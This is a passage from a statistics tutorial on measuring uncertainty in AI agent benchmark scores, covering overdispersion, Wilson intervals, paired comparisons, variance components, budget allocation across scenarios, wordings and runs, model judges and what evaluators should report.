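*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that evaluators can find it hard to express what they know about a model's performance as a prior distribution, and that fitting a hierarchical model can take more computation than a bootstrap. But a hierarchical model can represent correlations between tasks that the usual resampling misses. The shop has 50 scenarios and equal numbers of runs, so it would gain little from using a hierarchical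 model for its headline score.

### More spread than coin flips would produce

The other workshop paper, Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, starts with a *Rasch model*, which gives every agent an ability and every task a difficulty. The difference between the two sets the log-odds of success. If an agent has a predicted 50% chance on a task, five runs should behave like five coin flips, with a variance of 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 in the number of successes.

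Real results are often more spread out than this, a condition called *overdispersion*. Buran and Čadek's model therefore lets the actual success probability vary around the predicted one according to a beta distribution. A single number, κ, controls how tightly. In the usual form of this *beta-binomial* model, the variance of the number of successes in R runs is

R × p(1 − p) × [1 + (R − 1)/(κ + 1)]

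The expression in square brackets is the design effect from earlier, with 1/(κ + 1) as the correlation between runs. With κ = 4 and a predicted success rate of 50%, the number of successes in five runs has a variance of 2.25, compared with 1.25 if the runs were independent.

Buran and Čadek fitted the model to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and to Toolathlon (*The Tool Decathlon*). The extra parameter markedly improved the fit on both. The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard approaches had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. The order of a leaderboard can therefore be nearly right but less certain than it appears.

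*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, found the same pattern. The beta-binomial version of its Rasch model predicted left-out results much better than the plain version, by 155 units of log predictive density with a standard error of 21. Letting vulnerabilities differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones did not improve the predictions further.

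*HoF-Bench* interprets the result as correlation between repeated passes. Such correlation can arise even if no run influences the next. In a Rasch model, agents of equal ability have the same chance of success on any given task. But if one agent is unusually good with spreadsheets and another with calendars, their repeated runs will mostly succeed on some tasks and mostly fail on others. The plain model has no term for these differences, so they show up in κ. Part of the overdispersion is probably the agent-by-scenario variation that matters when comparing agents.

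### Few scenarios, and scores near 0 or 100%

Suppose an agent always succeeds on 95% of scenarios and always fails on the other 5%. A test with ten randomly drawn scenarios has a 60% chance of including none that the agent fails. In that case every scenario average is 100%, so the estimated standard error is zero. All the formulas based on the spread of the averages then give an interval from 100% to 100%, as do both kinds of bootstrap, which have no failures to draw. With 50 scenarios, the chance of including no scenario the agent fails drops to about 8%.

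A t value corrects for estimating the spread from few scenarios, provided the averages are roughly normal, but it can't account for a kind of failure that hasn't appeared in the data.

The *Wilson interval* copes better with extreme scores. For n independent results with a success rate of p, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula pulls the centre of the interval towards 50%, roughly as if the evaluator had seen two more successes and two more failures. If all the shop's runs succeeded, it could count each scenario as a single result and report an interval from 92.9% to 100%. Counting the 1,000 runs as independent would put the lower limit at 99.6%, which 50 scenarios can't support.

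When only a few runs have failed, the evaluator can use a Wilson interval with an effective sample size. Anglin calculates this size from the clustered standard error, then multiplies it by the squared ratio of z to the t value. Suppose an agent scores 96% on 20 scenarios with a standard error of 2.68 points. The ordinary t interval runs from 90.4% to 101.6%. The effective sample size is 0.96 × 0.04 / 0.0268², or about 53, and the adjustment for 20 scenarios lowers it to 47. The resulting Wilson interval runs from 86.1% to 98.9%. In Anglin's simulations, intervals adjusted for both clustering and the number of scenarios contained the true value about 95% of the time.

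D'Oro and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals for single configurations, which evaluators often run only three times. In their simulation, intervals from the ordinary formula contained the true success rate 25% of the time, against about 95% for Wilson's. The ordinary interval usually had no width, because about 68% of configurations had failed every time and 32% had succeeded every time. The 25% figure depends on the simulation's assumption that no true success rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so a zero-width interval at either value always counts as wrong. If the agent really cannot do some of the tasks, the ordinary formula performs better than it did in the simulation.

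Researchers disagree about how many scenarios are too few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue that intervals based on the normal approximation usually understate the uncertainty of small benchmarks dramatically. Wang replies that with 100 questions, the errors matter only for very small p-values. Both can be right, because the approximation's accuracy depends on the score as well as the number of scenarios. With a t value, the shop's 50 scenarios are adequate at a score of 70% but would not be at 98%.

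### Two agents on the same scenarios

Suppose the shop has a new version of its agent and wants to know whether it is better. Both versions handle the same scenarios in the same wordings. The table shows four scenarios with invented success rates, each from 20 runs.

| Scenario | Current agent | New agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked kettle | 80% | 90% | +10 |
| Lost parcel | 35% | 50% | +15 |
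| Wrong colour | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Late delivery | 60% | 75% | +15 |
| Average | 67.5% | 77.5% | +10 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 26.0 | 20.2 | 7.1 |

Lost parcels are hard for both agents. Subtracting one agent's success rate from the other's within each scenario removes such shared difficulty, so the differences vary much less than the success rates do. Treating the two averages as separate measurements would give the gap a standard error of √(26.0²/4 + 20.2²/4) = 16.5 points. The paired standard error is 7.1/√4, or 3.5 points. Four scenarios are still too few to tell whether the agents differ, because the t value for three degrees of freedom is 3.18 and the interval is 10 ± 11 points, which includes zero.

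For the full test, the shop takes the same four steps as before but applies them to the 50 differences. Miller recommends paired analysis wherever two models answer the same questions, and calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no further data. He also suggests publishing the correlation between the two sets of scores, which lets a reader work out the paired standard error:

SE(A − B) = √(SE²_A + SE²_B − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B)

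How much pairing helps depends on which effects the agents share. Suppose both agents have the shop's variance components, with invented correlations of 0.8 between their scenario effects and 0.5 between their wording effects. Subtracting one agent's score from the other's leaves 2 × (1 − 0.8) × 0.10 = 0.04 of scenario variance and 2 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.03 = 0.03 of wording variance. One agent's rollouts have no counterpart in the other's, so the chance variation of both remains, which adds 2 × 0.08 = 0.16.

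| Source | Divided by | Unpaired variance | Paired variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 50 | 0.20/50 = 0.00400 | 0.04/50 = 0.00080 |
| Wordings | 200 | 0.06/200 = 0.00030 | 0.03/200 = 0.00015 |
| Rollouts | 1,000 | 0.16/1,000 = 0.00016 | 0.16/1,000 = 0.00016 |
| Total | | 0.00446 | 0.00111 |
| Standard error | | 6.7 points | 3.3 points |

Without pairing, the shop would need about 200 scenarios per agent to reach the same 3.3 points.

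The smallest gap that a test will probably detect follows from the standard error. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80%. The paired comparison can therefore detect a gap of about 9 points, and the unpaired one a gap of about 19. (These are approximations. Two agents with different success rates can't have exactly the same components, since each set adds up to p(1 − p).)

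Comparing two separate intervals can also mislead because it ignores the pairing. Suppose the current agent scores 70% and the new one 78%, each with an interval of roughly ±9 points. The two intervals overlap heavily, but the paired interval for the difference is 8 ± 6.7 points, which excludes zero.

The remaining 0.04 of scenario variance is the part of each scenario's difficulty that affects one agent more than the other. The 0.03 for wordings is similar, since one version might handle angry messages better and the other vague ones. If the shop wrote new messages for the second agent, none of the wording variance would cancel, but the standard error would rise only from 3.3 to 3.5 points. In a crossed design with one template, however, the template may favour one agent in every scenario, and rank changes under rewording show that this can happen.

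An evaluator can also pair the two versions by testing them under the same conditions. If the shop runs both through the same provider on the same days, slow or faulty service will tend to affect them alike. If it runs one this week and the other next week, any effect of a change in the service will be included in the measured difference between them.

A bootstrap has to preserve the pairing too. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) draws whole tasks with replacement and keeps every matched pair of results for each task drawn, across all models and repetitions. It does this 5,000 times for its main comparison. It also recalculates the result with each model left out in turn, to check whether a single model is responsible for the effect.

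### Repetition is worth more in a comparison

Repeating the same messages soon stops improving the precision of one agent's score. Pairing removes much of the variance between scenarios but none of the rollout variance, which therefore makes up a larger share of what is left. The table gives standard errors in percentage points, assuming 50 scenarios with one message each and the same variance components and correlations as above.

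| Rollouts per message | One agent's score | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | 5.1 | 3.7 |

Unlimited repetition narrows the interval for one score by 21%, but it narrows the interval for the difference by 45%.

Wang measured this effect by comparing all pairs of models on many benchmarks, using millions of question-level results. In paired comparisons, prediction noise (variation between answers to the same question) was usually larger than data noise (variation between questions). On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each model answered each problem about 1,000 times, and the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

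One of his examples is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, pairing and averaging over repeated answers reduce the error as follows.

| Method | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 12 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
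| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing the agents' results by problem or averaging several answers per problem cuts the standard error by a third, and doing both cuts it by at least two thirds. Averaging alone leaves in the variance from problem difficulty, and pairing single answers leaves in the variance from chance.

He also offers the rule of thumb that, with one answer per question, the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's results. To see why, suppose two models have the same chance of success, u, on any given question. Their difference then varies only by chance, with a variance of 2u(1 − u). If u varies across questions according to a particular beta distribution with mean p, which fitted his data well, the average of 2u(1 − u) is exactly p(1 − p). The shop's invented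 components sum to 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.16 = 0.23, fairly close to the rule's 0.21. A reader who knows only an accuracy and the number of questions can use the rule to judge roughly whether a published gap is significant.

There is less evidence on the two kinds of noise for agents. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard has one attempt per task, so Wang could estimate only the total noise for the agents on it. He separated the two kinds for a pair of models trained from the same starting point, and found that the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive training checkpoints raised the difference between the models from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. But two versions of one model probably find the same tasks hard, and agents built on unrelated models may agree less on which tasks are hard. Lower temperatures can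 also reverse the pattern. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total noise was about the same.

Separating the two kinds of noise requires the same correction for chance as in the kettle calculation. The correction matters more for differences, because the remaining variation between questions is small. With five answers per question on MATH500, estimates of the variance components were typically off by 70% without the correction, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions didn't help, because every question had the same bias.

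Miller's formula for planning a comparison includes both kinds of noise. The number of questions needed to detect a gap of δ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance between questions of the paired difference, σ²_A and σ²_B are the two models' variances between answers, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. In his example, both models' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, with a correlation of 0.5. He takes ω² to be 1/9 and finds that detecting a three-point gap without any chance variation requires 969 questions. This seems to be a slip: the stated assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, and about 727 questions. With 198 questions and a chance variance of 1/6 for each model, going from one answer to ten lowers the detectable gap from 12.9 to 6.8 points. (The published figures are 13.2 and 7.5.)

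Enough repetition can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang imagines two models, one that answers every true/false question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. With enough answers, we can be sure the second is better on average, but both score 100% if only each model's most frequent answer to each question counts. Each customer of the shop gets one attempt, so the average is the right measure for the shop, which still has to decide whether a one-point gain justifies the change.

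### Comparing many agents at once

Testing many pairs raises the chance of a false alarm. With five versions of its agent, the shop would have ten pairs to compare. *Holm's method* corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, without letting any adjusted value fall below the one before it.

Chandrahas (2026) presents *evalci*, a software library for such comparisons, and applies the method to the published scores of nine older language models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After the correction for the 36 possible pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. By a simple calculation from the published scores, all three would have been significant without the correction.

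Per-question results were not public, so Chandrahas had to compare the models without pairing their results by question. If the models tend to find the same questions hard, a paired test could detect gaps that the unpaired test missed. The analysis also treats the questions as independent, which would make the gaps look more certain than they are if some questions are closely related.

D'Oro and colleagues estimated how much someone could lose by relying on overconfident intervals to choose between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro for each phone app. They defined expected regret as the chance of picking the worse model multiplied by the true gap between the two. The total was 9.8% with ordinary intervals. The hierarchical bootstrap lowered it to 6.0% because it showed no significant difference on three apps where the ordinary intervals had shown one. This calculation assigns zero regret to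 an undecided comparison. A firm that has to deploy one of the models must still choose, and a wider interval only shows that the test gives little reason to prefer either.

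## Dividing a budget and reporting the result

A new scenario costs far more than another run. For each of the shop's scenarios, someone has to set up the order records, work out the correct refund and test the checker. Suppose this costs $200 per scenario, while writing and checking a message costs $10 and a run costs $1 in model fees. These prices are invented, like the variance components.

### From prices to a design

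If the three prices are c_S, c_W and c_R, a scenario with all its wordings and rollouts costs c_S + W c_W + WR c_R. Dividing the budget by this cost gives the number of scenarios, S. The variance formula then becomes

Var(mean) = (σ²_S + σ²_W/W + σ²_R/(WR)) × (c_S + W c_W + WR c_R) / budget

The budget only scales the result, so the best values of W and R are the same for $1,000 as for $100,000. Multiplying out the brackets gives nine products. Three contain neither W nor R, and the other six form three pairs:

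- W c_W σ²_S and c_S σ²_W/W
- R c_R σ²_W and c_W σ²_R/R
- WR c_R σ²_S and c_S σ²_R/(WR)

In each pair, one product grows as the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting the first two pairs equal gives

W = √(c_S σ²_W / (c_W σ²_S))

R = √(c_W σ²_R / (c_R σ²_W))

These values also make the third pair equal, so no other combination does better. The evaluator then runs as many such scenarios as the budget allows.

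For the shop, W = √(200 × 0.03 / (10 × 0.10)) = 2.4 and R = √(10 × 0.08 / (1 × 0.03)) = 5.2. The table shows what $10,000 buys with whole numbers near these values and with some other designs. It also shows the results if each rollout cost $20, as it might for an agent that works for hours. Standard errors are in percentage points and apply to new scenarios.

| Wordings × rollouts | Scenarios, $1 rollouts | Standard error | Scenarios, $20 rollouts | Standard error |
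|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 47 | 6.7 | 43 | 7.0 |
| 3 × 1 | 42 | 5.7 | 34 | 6.3 |
| 2 × 5 | 43 | 5.3 | 23 | 7.3 |
| 4 × 5 | 38 | 5.4 | 15 | 8.6 |
| 1 × 20 | 43 | 5.6 | 16 | 9.2 |
| 10 × 10 | 25 | 6.4 | 4 | 16.1 |

When a rollout costs $1, the standard error changes very little around the optimal R. Even 20 rollouts per message give a standard error only 0.3 points above the minimum. When a rollout costs $20, the formula gives R = 1.2, so the shop should run each message about once, since extra runs would waste money.

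At the exact optimum, each source's share of the money equals its share of the variance, so comparing the two shares is a quick way to check an existing design. The shop's 50 × 4 × 5 test would cost $13,000, with 77% spent on scenarios, which cause 90% of the variance. The shop should therefore have bought a few more scenarios and fewer wordings, although the best design for $13,000 would have lowered the standard error by less than 0.1 points.

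Zhou and colleagues give the corresponding formula for tests with one wording per problem. On their programming problems, repeating runs is worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem are best when it costs about 88. If the true cost were ten times higher, using five runs would make the interval 1.3% wider than using the best number for that cost, and if it were ten times lower, 9% wider.

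### When the scenarios are already fixed

Some evaluators can't add scenarios. A public benchmark has a fixed list of tasks, and a firm may have records of only 50 real incidents. The formula for R still applies because it doesn't include the cost or variance of scenarios. The remaining money goes to wordings.

Suppose the shop has 50 finished scenarios and $3,000 to spend on them, or $60 each. Four messages per scenario, with five rollouts each, give a standard error of 1.5 points for the success rate on these scenarios. One message per scenario with 50 rollouts costs the same and gives a standard error of 2.5 points. For new scenarios, the earlier limit of 4.5 points still applies.

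Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider an even narrower target. An evaluator plans five runs of each of 880 coding tasks but can carry out only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs, and wants to estimate the average that all 4,400 would give. If all five runs of each task would have the same outcome, one run per task gives exactly the right score. But the evaluator can't tell from one run per task whether they would, because tasks whose outcomes vary from run to run could produce the same results. A valid interval has to allow for that possibility.

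Cheng and colleagues therefore run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, choosing all the runs before seeing any results. If few of the 220 pairs disagree, the missing runs probably wouldn't change the score much. One of their formulas gives an interval of about ±1.0 point if no pair disagrees. With no repeats, the standard bound they use gives about ±4.6 points. (Both figures are calculated from the published formulas.)

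They tested the approach by sampling from recorded results on the LiveCodeBench benchmark. With 1,100 outputs, its intervals were narrower on average in 15 of 16 model configurations than those from choosing runs at random from the full list. The median reduction in width was 30.6%. The guarantee covers only the planned runs of these tasks.

### Comparisons, single scenarios and rare failures

A paired comparison of two agents needs more wordings per scenario. Both agents use the same scenarios and messages, so the shop pays for these once, but each rollout now costs $2 because both agents run. With the paired components from the earlier example (0.04, 0.03 and 0.16), the formulas give W = 3.9 and R = 5.2. The shop's four wordings and five rollouts are close to the best design for comparing two versions of its agent.

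A separate claim about each scenario needs many more runs. To estimate a 70% success rate on one message to within 10 points, the shop needs about 81 runs of that message. If a failure occurs in 10% of runs, a set of five runs would miss it 59% of the time.

Ruling out rare failures takes even more runs. If an agent succeeds in all n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The shop would need 299 successful runs in a row to show that the failure rate on one message is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

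The evaluator also has to decide where rare failures might come from. Many rollouts can expose an agent that fails 1% of the time on every request, but if the agent always fails on 1% of situations, the evaluator needs many scenarios, because repeating the other 99% will never reveal the problem. Claiming that fewer than 1% of all requests fail therefore requires about 300 different scenarios drawn at random, even if each runs only once.

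### What a pilot can decide

The variance components in the formulas usually have to be estimated from a pilot. Because the optimum is flat, using fairly inaccurate estimates to choose W and R raises the standard error only slightly. Suppose a pilot puts the shop's wording component at 0.12, four times its true value. The formulas then give about five wordings and three rollouts, and the true standard error with $10,000 is 5.5 points instead of 5.3. If the pilot puts the component at a quarter of its true value, the formulas give one wording and ten rollouts, and the true standard error is also 5.5 points.

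An estimate of zero would be more troublesome, because the formulas would then give no wordings and infinitely many rollouts. The shop should still use at least two wordings, since with only one it couldn't detect that the pilot was wrong.

A small pilot is much less reliable for predicting the standard error itself. If ten scenarios happened to give a scenario component of 0.05 instead of the true 0.10, the shop would expect a standard error of 4.1 points from 43 scenarios and get 5.3. The shop should use the pilot to choose the design, then calculate the interval from the full results.

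Tests of pilot studies on real data show a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to predict the intraclass correlation on the other half, with an average error of about 0.1. Using all five runs reduced the error only to 0.08, because most of it came from the choice of problems.

Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* compares a $16 pilot with a $75 study in which language models judged the political ideology of texts. The pilot ranked the main sources of variance correctly. It predicted the full study's variance to within 5.8% when the models compared pairs of texts, but its prediction was 25.5% too low when they rated texts from 1 to 5. The pilot used a subset of the full study's data, so a pilot with separate data might have done worse.

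### Decision studies for models, prompts and judges

A decision study can start from a target precision instead of a budget. To reach a standard error of 3 points with two wordings and five rollouts, the shop would need 137 scenarios, which would cost about $31,500.

When the aim is to rank several agents, the target can be the generalizability coefficient, which the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter defines as

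G = variance between agents / (variance between agents + error variance)

The error variance includes only errors that can change the ranking. In the paired example, it is about 0.00056 per agent for the 50 × 4 × 5 design. If the agents' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, G would be 0.95, above the chapter's example target of 0.90. For closely matched agents with a standard deviation of 3 points, G would be only 0.62. The chapter also accounts for costs, but in its example items are cheap and human raters are expensive, so the best design can differ greatly from the shop's.

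Messing applies decision studies to tests that vary the prompt, temperature and model as well as the item. His mixed model describes each result as

result = mean + item + prompt + temperature + model + interactions + residual

The interactions allow for cases such as a prompt that helps on some items and hurts on others. Items and prompts are random effects, while temperature and model are fixed effects because the evaluator chooses them deliberately. The residual corresponds to the shop's rollout component. When the model is a judge, an item is an answer for it to grade.

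For one model at one temperature, with N items, V prompts and R repeats, the predicted variance of the average is

Var(mean) = (σ²_item + σ²_item×temperature)/N + (σ²_prompt + σ²_prompt×temperature)/V + σ²_item×prompt/(NV) + σ²_residual/(NVR)

This is the earlier formula for shared templates, with two extra terms for the effects of temperature on particular items and prompts.

Messing also counts a changed harness as another prompt variant, so readers need to check whether a published "prompt" share includes harness effects, which the shop would leave out of its wording component.

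### Halving the error on MMLU

Messing used 200 MMLU questions to test whether a decision study improves the use of a budget. The first strategy asked each question once with a single prompt, and the second asked each question three times with the same prompt. The third used a decision study to divide the calls among questions, prompts and repeats. It added questions first, then added prompts once it had used all 200 questions.

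At larger budgets, the third strategy roughly halved the error. The other two stopped improving when they ran out of questions. Their 95% intervals contained the true value 91–93% of the time. The decision study's intervals contained it at least 98% of the time, so they were somewhat wider than necessary.

The experiment measures accuracy on the same pool of 200 questions. Once an evaluator has asked all of them, the choice of questions no longer causes any error, and the prompt matters much more. This result is therefore compatible with the finding that questions contribute most of the variance of the average score and prompts only 2.7%. Removing that 2.7% would lower the standard error by only 1.4%.

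The shop would see the same effect with 1,000 runs on its 50 scenarios. Replacing 20 rollouts of one wording per scenario with four wordings and five rollouts of each lowers the standard error for these scenarios by 42%, from 2.6 points to 1.5. For new scenarios, the standard error falls by 9%, from 5.2 points to 4.7. The halving on MMLU therefore supports using several prompts with a fixed set of questions, but it isn't evidence that extra prompts would reduce the error as much for a claim about new questions.

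### When the judge matters more than the wording

A test graded by a language model has a fourth source of variance, because another judge might give different verdicts. In Messing's analysis of the safety test AILuminate, differences between judges contribute 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreements over particular answers contribute another 16.7%, and prompt wording contributes less than 0.5%.

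The prompts in this analysis are instructions to the judge, so the result doesn't show whether the wording of a user's request matters. The instructions can still matter, because particular combinations of prompt and judge contribute a further 12.4%. A language model wrote the alternative instructions, and Messing warns that instructions written by different researchers might vary more.

These percentages are shares of the variance of an average, which can differ greatly from shares of the variance of single results. Suppose the shop replaced its database checker with one model judge, differences in strictness between possible judges accounted for 0.002 of the total variance of 0.21, and the rollout component fell to 0.078 as a result. The shares would then be as follows.

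| Source | Component | Share for single results | Divided by | Share for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 0.100 | 48% | 50 | 47% |
| Wordings | 0.030 | 14% | 200 | 4% |
| Rollouts | 0.078 | 37% | 1,000 | 2% |
| Judges | 0.002 | 1% | 1 | 47% |

The judge accounts for only 1% of the variance of single results but 47% of the variance of the average, because its strictness, like a shared template, affects all 1,000 runs alike. Its share would be even larger if the same judge scored 1,000 scenarios run once each. A share of the variance of an average therefore applies only to a particular design, and an evaluator needs the variance components themselves to predict the variance under another design.

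These shares are easy to confuse, as two versions of Messing's paper show. The version dated April 2026 attributes 43.9% of the variance of single verdicts to judges disagreeing about particular answers. The current version attributes 43.8% of the variance of the average to overall differences between judges. The percentages are almost the same, but they describe different effects as shares of different totals.

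Adding judges can lower the standard error at much less cost than adding scenarios. According to *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), a verdict from a model judge costs $0.01 or less. At that price, two more judges would cost the shop about $20 for all 1,000 runs and would lower the standard error from 6.5 points to 5.4. The same reduction would require 75 more scenarios, which would cost about $19,500. Running the original judge again would reduce only the chance variation in its verdicts, which is already small in the average.

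In the safety analysis of the April 2026 version, Messing predicts that moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each would lower the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design but lower the standard error by only another 3%. These costs include model calls but not writing new items, so the balance would shift further towards adding judges and prompts if items were expensive.

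Averaging several judges can't remove an error they all share. To find such errors, an evaluator needs labels from a more trustworthy source, such as experts. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) divides a budget between cheap judge scores and expensive labels with a square-root formula like the one for wordings and rollouts. In its example, the best share of answers to label was about 17%, while the study had labelled 5%.

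### What to report

Messing surveyed 13 widely used benchmarks and annotation studies and found none that included the effect of prompt wording in its reported uncertainty. Several, including SWE-bench and MMLU, reported no interval. In January 2026, NIST announced draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance covers AI agents and has a section on analysing and reporting results.

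For an agent's score, a reader needs the following details.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| S, W and R separately | A total of 1,000 runs could mean 1,000 scenarios or one |
| Where the scenarios came from | The interval covers only situations that the sampling could have produced |
| Who wrote the wordings, and whether scenarios shared them | Model-written messages may be too uniform, and a shared template affects every run |
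| What the evaluator reset between rollouts | Leftover data can make runs depend on one another |
| The target of inference | The same score can have an interval of ±1.8 or ±9.3 points |
| The method behind the interval | An interval that treats all runs as independent may be far too narrow |
| The variance components, where estimated | Readers can calculate intervals for other targets and plan other designs |

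The report should also include the model version, harness, temperature and dates of the runs. If a model graded the results, the report should name that model and include its grading instructions.

Evaluators should also disclose how many configurations they tried before choosing one. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the shop's success rate varied across templates with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, as in the earlier example, trying ten templates and reporting the best would inflate the score by about 5 points, even with unlimited scenarios and rollouts. Messing cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the highest score.

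If the shop drew its scenarios from last year's messages and had people write the wordings, it could report its result in one sentence:

> The agent succeeded in 70% of 1,000 runs. The runs covered 50 scenarios drawn at random from last year's customer messages, with four wordings of each scenario, written by different people, and five rollouts of each wording. The database was reset for every rollout. The 95% interval for the success rate on new scenarios of this kind is 60.5% to 79.5%, calculated from the 50 scenario averages. The estimated variance components are 0.10 for scenarios, 0.03 for wordings and 0.08 for rollouts.

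A reader could use these components to predict that a test of the same agent with 200 scenarios, two wordings and five rollouts would have a standard error of 2.5 points.
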